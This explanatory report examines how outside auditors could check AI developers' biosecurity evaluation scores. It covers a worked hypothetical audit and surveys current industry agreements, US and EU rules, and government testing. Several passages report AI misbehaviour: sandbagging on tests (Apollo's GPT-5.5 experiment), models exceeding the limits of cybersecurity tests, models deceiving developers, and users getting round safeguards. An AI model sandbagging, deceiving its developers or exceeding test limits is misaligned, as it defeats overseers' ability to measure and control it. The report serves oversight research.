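| Fix the claim and the checkpoint | The score may describe a different model from the one released | The company may change the model later |
| Rerun the test on private questions | The model may have memorised the original questions, or learned to fail them | The new questions may have the same weaknesses as the old ones |
| Search the training data | Copies of the questions may have raised the score | The search may miss reworded copies |
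| Vary the elicitation | A poor setup may have hidden some ability | Someone may find a better setup later |
| Test a helpful-only version | Refusals may have hidden some ability | Removing the refusals may have changed the model in other ways |
| Regrade a sample | The automatic grader may have made mistakes | The human graders may make the same mistakes |
| Inspect unreported runs | The company may have picked a convenient result | The company may have kept some records out of sight |
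| Publish the finding | Readers may know only what the company tells them | Redactions may hide something important |

#### Fixing the claim and rerunning the test

Before testing anything, the auditor has to settle whether "below our threshold" describes the product that customers will use or what the model could do if its safeguards failed. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a working group on biology evaluations that treats each result as a fact about one specified system tested by one specified procedure. The system includes the prompts, settings, tools and safeguards as well as the model.

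Here, the auditor and the company agree that the policy concerns underlying ability. They write out the full claim: without refusals or filters, and with good elicitation, this checkpoint would answer fewer than 60% of such questions correctly on the first attempt. They record in advance what result would count against the claim. After the release, the auditor compares the checkpoint's answer pattern with the public model's to check that they are the same model.

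The auditor then commissions 500 new questions on the same subjects and sets aside 100 of them for trying out different setups. The model gets 220 of the other 400 right, or 55%, with the company's original settings. That is close to the published 54%, so nothing suggests that the model had memorised the original questions or that the company had trained it to fail them.

Writing 500 questions would cost about $0.6 million at the estimated rate for VCT ($0.4 million for 322 questions). That is as much as the top estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. At that price, auditors would probably have to share a bank of questions and replace some of them for each audit.

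The new questions, some of which may be hazardous, could also leak through the company's logs. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's questions without permission. A technical barrier would protect the questions better than a promise, and Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software from OpenMined that hides the test from the company and the model from the tester. As of January 2026, they had used it only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

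#### Searching the training data

Next, the auditor searches the training data for the company's original 300 questions and finds close copies of nine. The model had answered eight of those nine correctly. Without the nine, its score is 154 out of 291, or 53%.

Contamination usually raises a score, so finding it makes a claim that a model is below a threshold more believable. Searching for contamination would matter far more if the company had reported a score above 60% and a critic suspected it of exaggerating.

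An auditor doesn't need a copy of a company's training data to search it, which matters because companies may object that a search would expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues list controlled queries as one form of access, in which the auditor submits a search and the company's system returns the matches. The company already has the 300 questions, so searching for them wouldn't leak the auditor's private ones.

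Auditors who work for several companies could also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Companies have handled similar problems during mergers with "clean teams", whose members see a rival's confidential information but stay out of decisions in which they could use it.

#### Looking for hidden ability

The auditor now tries different prompts, more thinking time and biology software on the 100 trial questions, then runs the best setup once on the other 400. The model gets 232 right, or 58%.

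The auditor keeps the two sets of questions separate because a setup can suit particular questions by luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, warns in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* that elicitation can overfit in this way. It advises evaluators to record each change they make, the reason for it and its effect on the result.

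If the score was still rising when the auditor's budget ran out, 58% would be a minimum and would offer little support for a claim that the model is below 60%. OpenAI cites a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which giving models ten times as much text to work with improved their performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

The model might also recognise the test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research looked for this in GPT-5.5 by leading it to believe that a high score could block its release or cause its developers to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test, compared with none of the samples in a version without the threat. Auditors therefore need to read the model's reasoning as well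 as its answers, although even that can't prove the model is doing its best.

In the invented audit, the released version refused 40 of the 400 questions, and the auditor counted those as wrong. A helpful-only version answers all 40 and gets 24 of them right. Its total is 256 out of 400, or 64%, which is above the threshold.

With 400 questions, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the model's true score on questions of this kind could be between 59% and 69%. The audit hasn't quite proved that the model is over the line, but the evidence now suggests that it is, contrary to the company's claim that it was under.

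A company might hesitate to give outsiders a helpful-only model. A malicious evaluator could misuse it, and a thief who obtained the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could run it with no safeguards. The audit doesn't require a copy of the weights, so the company can reduce both risks by keeping them on its own servers and giving the auditor a temporary, monitored account. Deeper access carries more risk, because an outsider who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers can sometimes work out details of its design.

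Outside testing can also go wrong without anyone intending harm. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests run by two outside partners. Biology questions give a model much less opportunity to do this, but an audit that included long computer tasks would need precautions against it.

#### Checking the grades and the company's records

Two biologists regrade 100 randomly chosen answers from the helpful-only model without seeing the automatic grades. They accept six answers that the grader had rejected and reject four that it had accepted. The number of accepted answers therefore rises by two, which is too small a difference to change the finding. If the difference had been ten, the auditor would have had to regrade the whole test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers this comparison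 with human judgement one of the most important additions when evaluators switch to automatic grading.

The company's logs then show that it tested the released version four times, scoring 54%, 56%, 57% and 59%, and published the lowest score. The average of 56.5% is still below the threshold, so publishing the lowest looks bad but didn't change the result. More seriously, the company also tested a helpful-only version, which scored 62%, and left that score out of the system card.

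There might be an innocent explanation. For example, the team might have believed the policy covered only the finished product. The auditor can check this by reading the records of the release decision and interviewing the people who made it. If the company withholds its logs without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. To find runs it doesn't know about, the auditor might have to account for all the company's computing, but Brundage and colleagues expect this only at the higher assurance levels.

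#### Time and staff

Companies also worry about delay. Twenty business days is four weeks, and the model may change during that time. To shorten the delay, the auditor could write questions, recruit graders and study the company's policy in advance. It could also run the full set of tests on an early checkpoint and repeat a smaller set on the final one. The smaller set would have to include the helpful-only test, because a late change to the model could matter most there.

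The audit would also take time from staff preparing the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the auditor and using standard terms, so the two sides don't have to negotiate everything from scratch.

#### What the audit can't settle

The auditor would report that the released model scored 58% with its refusals in place and 64% without them, and that the evidence doesn't support the company's claim. The auditor would also describe the methods in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat them where possible, as ISED recommends. The audit would be close to AAL-2 because it relied on training data and internal records.

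None of this shows whether 60% is the right threshold, which uplift trials would have to test. If the company had set its threshold at 80%, the same model would have passed easily, and an honest auditor would have had to confirm that result.

### How a correct audit can mislead

People who hear that an auditor has checked a company's biosecurity score may conclude that the company's models are safe. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an accurate audit of one part of a company can give a false impression of the whole.

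An audit of a company's main chatbot would not cover any riskier models the company may have, such as a version with lighter safeguards for approved biologists.

The product can also change after the audit. The company might give the model a new search tool or relax a filter, and either could change the risk even if the model itself stayed the same.

Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may carry it out when other software breaks the request into small steps. Conversely, strong filters may make a dangerous model fairly safe to use.

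Finally, an audit of the public product may overlook poor security elsewhere in the company. If someone stole the model, they could run it without the filters the auditor tested.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine the company as a whole. They also want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse when one of them changes. Such an audit would reduce the risk of false assurance, but it would take longer and cost more. A narrow audit is still useful for checking whether a particular score is right. Its report should list, near the top, the models and risks the auditor didn't examine.

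Audits could also become less informative over time if auditors always run the same checks, because companies may learn to satisfy them without making their models safer. Brundage and colleagues suggest fixing the goals of an audit in advance while letting the methods change as the technology does.

### Who may redact the report

The company in the invented audit might ask the auditor to remove the 64% result, arguing that it comes from a confidential version of the model. The contract would determine whether the auditor had to comply.

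OpenAI reviews and approves outside assessors' publications, and says it does so to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. The contract excerpts it has published treat the output of unreleased models as confidential. One excerpt lets researchers publish results from a publicly available version, but a company would rarely release a helpful-only version of its leading model. Under terms like these, publishing the most important result of the hypothetical audit could require the company's permission.

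SecureBio doesn't let companies remove unfavourable results from its reports, but it withholds hazardous material of its own accord. It decides what is hazardous by consulting people from universities, civil society and government, or by checking whether the material falls within the requests that a model should refuse under its BioTIER test.

Brundage and colleagues propose that the full report go to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to a regulator. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. The company could correct factual errors in the draft, and its objections would be recorded where appropriate. An arbitrator or a standards body would settle disputes over redactions.

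These rules fit biosecurity well because the two reasons for secrecy should be judged by different people. A company is well placed to identify its own trade secrets, but it shouldn't decide alone what is too hazardous to publish. In the invented audit, the scores of 58% and 64% would help neither a competitor nor an attacker, so the public summary should include both scores.

### What should follow a bad finding

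An auditor can report that a claim is wrong, but it can't apply safeguards or stop a release. In the invented case, the company's own policy promised stricter safeguards at 60%, and the company can no longer show that the model is below that. So it should apply them before release, or immediately if the model is already out, and correct the system card. The auditor would then test the new safeguards, because the first audit didn't show whether they work.

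The company could instead dispute the finding by arguing that the auditor's questions were easier than its own, or that a range of 59% to 69% doesn't prove the model has crossed the threshold. The first objection deserves checking, perhaps by running an older model on both sets of questions. The second is weaker, because the company itself claimed to know which side of the threshold the model was on.

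Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes. This gives companies a reason to cooperate and may make the model safer sooner. But if the final report describes only the repaired model, readers won't learn that the original claim was wrong and will have no reason to be more careful with the company's next score. The report should include the first result as well as the repair.

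## Who audits biosecurity claims now and under what rules

As of early December 2026, no outside body appears to have fully audited a biosecurity score against the developer's own records. SecureBio has come closest, by reviewing the chemical and biological part of an Anthropic report. Other outsiders now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. But most of these arrangements followed the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, so they deal mainly with models that deceive their developers or break into computer systems.

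### Anthropic's three tiers of access

Anthropic set out its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge | None named |
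| Third | Roughly what an employee has | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have office space and company hardware at Anthropic, and can use internal systems much as its own risk assessment teams do. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or, in most cases, the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. The six also keep their work from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

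Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can remove only material in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly that Anthropic removed too much. These terms are strong, but METR specialises in what AI systems do on their own, not in biology. Its staff could presumably look at the records of a biology test, but neither Reuters nor Clubic reports that Anthropic has asked them to. Faculty, the Accenture business, will run model evaluations and adversarial tests, but it has no reported role in biology either.

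SecureBio has the least access and needs permission to publish. It published a trial review of Anthropic's previous risk report and, according to Reuters, is now checking the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had not been running on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. Anthropic used a Claude model to search the conversations for harmful biological content, and its staff read 92 of the transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse.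 Even so, Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low", as stated in its February report, to "low".

The February report had not considered the feedback platforms, so a reviewer who saw only that report could have checked every argument in it and still missed the problem. Monitoring records might not have helped, because the fault that switched off the filters also switched off the logging. To find a gap like this, an auditor needs to ask staff which systems carry traffic to the models and then test the filters on each one.

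In the August report, Anthropic also changed its threshold for help with novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. This leaves open whether they would have met the old one. A reviewer who applied only the current wording could confirm Anthropic's conclusion without addressing that question.

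It is unclear what would happen if SecureBio's review were unfavourable. SecureBio's rules bar developers from cutting unfavourable results, but Anthropic's first tier requires Anthropic's approval to publish. These rules would conflict if Anthropic withheld approval to block criticism, and nothing published seems to explain what SecureBio could do in that case.

Anthropic has let outsiders criticise it before. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research. METR wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion", partly because a staff survey used as evidence had a small sample and poorly framed questions. METR later spent about 11 weeks with internal data on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown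 Calls*, METR published its main finding, that the pace had roughly doubled in a year, but Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

A company has more legitimate reasons to redact information about biology than information about the pace of research, so SecureBio may face harder arguments over what to publish than METR has.

None of the reported terms lets an evaluator make Anthropic strengthen a safeguard or delay a release. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose its board, can request an external review of the risk report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the thezvi blog, that the trust didn't request one for the August report, and thinks it should next time.

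### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, but none of the agreements focuses on biology. The company's announcement, "Our first phase of embedded assessments", says the initial work will "focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Alignment here means whether a model does what its developer intends.

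ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each assessor will do:

- Apollo Research will look at whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It will also assess OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
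- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Some of this could help with biology indirectly, because Apollo looks for models that deliberately do badly on evaluations, and a model could do that on a biosecurity test. But Apollo's work wouldn't show whether the questions had leaked, whether the test was any good or whether OpenAI had left out a higher score.

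Apollo has published its terms in the most detail. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says the six will get relevant code, datasets, training results and intermediate checkpoints, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable.

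OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how the redaction affects what readers can judge. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

Under these terms, if an employee told a biosecurity assessor that OpenAI had tested a helpful-only model and left out the result, the assessor would have to find the log or persuade the company to confirm the story before reporting it. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it protects the company most when the company controls the only written evidence.

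Critics say the agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised independent evaluators in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

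OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz considers the four groups credible and welcomes the agreements, but he agrees that they don't meet Altman's pledge.

The critics are right about the wording, since an ordinary employee doesn't need approval to talk to colleagues. Assessors could still check a single biosecurity score without reading Slack if they had the test logs and the right checkpoints and could question the people who ran the test. The bigger problem is that OpenAI hasn't assigned any of its embedded assessors to check its biosecurity scores. Its biology claims still depend on its own staff and on pre-release tests by SecureBio and government testers, who run their own tests on the model and, as far as anyone has disclosed,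 don't inspect the company's records.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) stresses that it is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its four commitments:

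1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats".
2. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

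A biosecurity evaluation is one way for a company to monitor its models' capabilities, so an auditor could examine it under the third commitment. But the text doesn't require the auditor to cover every area. OpenAI says its four embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord, though none is about biology. An auditor might also decide that a test is operating as intended because staff ran it on time and recorded the score, without considering whether the test measures danger.

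The Accord doesn't define who may be an auditor or specify what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Avani Desai gives the example of a firm that reviews safety controls it helped to design. Her company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but anyone can confirm the omissions by reading the Accord.

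Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| By | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce plans for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance |

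Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes a passage from the White House statement that other reports shortened. According to the statement, the planned controls will monitor models' alignment around "critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity". Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the quotation matches the Accord's list.

The December deadline applies only to hiring an auditor, and the audit can finish later. Even the lightest audit in Brundage and colleagues' scheme takes weeks to months, so a board committee that met in January would probably have plans to review but few if any findings.

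The reports of the meeting don't name any company's auditor or mention a duty to publish the results. If an audit finds a problem, the Accord leaves the board committee to make sure the company fixes it, with no penalty if the company doesn't. The signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### State and European law

| Rule | Outside check | Timing | Does it reach biology scores? |
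|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory yearly audit of large developers | From 1 January 2028 | Probably, where a score bears on a promise in the developer's safety framework |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary assessment by state-approved bodies | Takes effect 1 January 2027; state to certify bodies by 1 January 2028 | Only if a developer volunteers |
| California AB 1405 | Registry of AI auditors | Signed 9 September 2026 | Indirectly, through standards for auditors |
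| New York RAISE Act | No compulsory audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Through disclosure only |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation of major risks, with exceptions | Published July 2025 | Yes, for companies that sign |

#### Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, or within 90 days of first qualifying as large if that is later. The bill text defines a large developer as one whose revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, was above $500 million in the previous year.

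The auditor gets much more access than the voluntary agreements guarantee. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says developers must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they have published. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that auditors need technical expertise in frontier AI safety. While the bill was still before lawmakers, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reported that an auditor could have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, which could not depend on the result.

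Under Illinois's frontier AI safety law, the auditor's report must state whether the developer has complied and make recommendations, according to DLA Piper (2026). The law also sets detailed requirements for publishing the report (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The developer's frontier AI framework explains how the developer will assess and manage catastrophic risks, and it determines whether the audit covers biology. California's 2025 frontier AI law counts expert-level help with biological weapons among those risks, and Skadden says the Illinois act generally follows the California and New York laws. The framework is therefore very likely to cover biosecurity evaluations.

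How strict the audit is would then depend on what the company had promised. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards for a model if its helpful-only version scores 60% on a biology test. An auditor would have to find out what that version scored, and could discover a result the company had left out. If the framework requires the company only to "consider" its test results, the company could comply with almost any score. The law could therefore give developers a reason to make vaguer promises.

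Law firms also describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden says the audit covers the act's obligations and the company's internal controls, while DLA Piper says it covers the section on frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also refers to the framework requirements. The difference could matter for biology scores, because the act separately requires a transparency report that summarises the developer's risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. On the narrower reading, an auditor might check that the company ran its biology tests but not have to check every number it published about them.

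Skadden adds that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Financial auditors have such standards, but frontier AI auditors don't yet. Unless someone writes them before 2028, the first auditors will have to work without them.

If an audit finds that a company has not complied, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies the audit rule covers, which earn $500 million a year. A published report that a company broke its own biosecurity rules would probably hurt it more, through lost trust, than the fine would.

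#### California and New York

California has chosen to build a supply of qualified auditors without requiring anyone to use them. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813, which he wrote, as a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations. These organisations will assess AI systems and models under the oversight of a state agency, and they must show that they have suitable expertise and use credible methods. A developer could ask one to check its biosecurity evaluations, but it could also request a different assessment or not take part.

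AB 1405, signed on the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The registry could help a company or regulator rule out an unsuitable auditor. Neither law appears to set a standard for testing AI models' biological ability.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's 2025 law, it requires large developers to disclose how they manage serious risks, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that neither law requires an independent audit. The Illinois act does, which Latham & Watkins calls its most significant departure from the other two. Disclosure rules may lead companies to publish more about their biology tests, and officials can investigate a company they suspect of lying, but the rules don't require anyone to check the information routinely.

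#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply.

The Code requires signatories to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others. It also expects qualified independent evaluators to test the model, in addition to the company's own staff. There are two main exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

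The Code applies more directly to biology than any of the US measures, but it calls for a new outside evaluation rather than an audit of the company's published score. Signatories report their assessments to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator may see a bad result even if the public doesn't. The Act allowed the European Commission to enforce these duties, including with fines, from August 2026.

The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator could matter in biosecurity, which has so few evaluators. A company has less reason to help new evaluators develop if their absence excuses it from outside testing.

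### Government testers

The British and American governments both test AI models for dangerous biological abilities, but they depend on developers for access before release. In Britain, the AI Security Institute does this testing, while the new AI Biosecurity Lab works on detection and countermeasures.

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The decision caused concern in the British government, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Anthropic had placed the model below its higher biological threshold only "with some uncertainty". It doesn't appear to have disclosed any other outside check of that judgement before release, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's word.

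Government testers used to be more open. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published the results. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model did worse than human experts on biology research questions, but beat them in some cases when it had bioinformatics tools. The American institute, now called CAISI, has since stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a system, which Crowell & Moring describes as voluntary, for the government to examine frontier models before release.

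The US government can act quickly against a model without an audit. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* describes how, after Anthropic released Claude Fable, officials became concerned that users could get round its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them.

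The worry in that case was cyberattacks. SecureBio argues that improvising like this over biology would be more dangerous, because a model's biological ability is harder to measure and is unlikely to cross a single obvious threshold. An official under pressure to decide within hours would have the developer's score and perhaps results from a few days of outside testing, but no agreed way to weigh them.

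### The gaps and the shortage of evaluators

SecureBio identifies three weaknesses in outside biology testing of AI models: access varies between developers, companies often decide what the tests cover, and nothing requires developers to act on the findings. The Illinois law should reduce the first two for large developers from 2028, but it will do less about the third unless a finding also shows that a company has broken its own framework.

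SecureBio proposes that the US government require an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys or uses. Developers that submitted their models for testing and fixed the problems would get some protection from lawsuits. These measures would give companies a commercial reason to cooperate without a general requirement. The legal protection could also be based on a weak test, so its value would depend on who set the standard. SecureBio also wants standard tests run with the same settings on every model. SecureBio would probably get more work from these changes, though its description of the gaps agrees with the published terms.

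Even with better rules, an auditor of biosecurity claims would need biologists who can judge hazardous answers and engineers who can draw out a model's full capabilities. Desai adds that technical evaluators and professional auditors have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. She points to a new service that combines a conventional audit of a company's controls with technical testing of AI agents, repeated every three months. A similar partnership could work for biology, but it would need specialists whom few auditing firms employ.

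The work is also expensive, and evaluators may need the developer's help to afford it. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reposted by McNerney's office, says METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free.

SecureBio is the only biosecurity specialist named in Anthropic's new programme, and it also tests OpenAI's models before release. Its work for the two companies can easily overlap. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol eight days later. If SecureBio had spent 20 business days on each company's models, which AEF-1 describes as often necessary, and had finished on the day of release, the two assessments would have overlapped for about three weeks.
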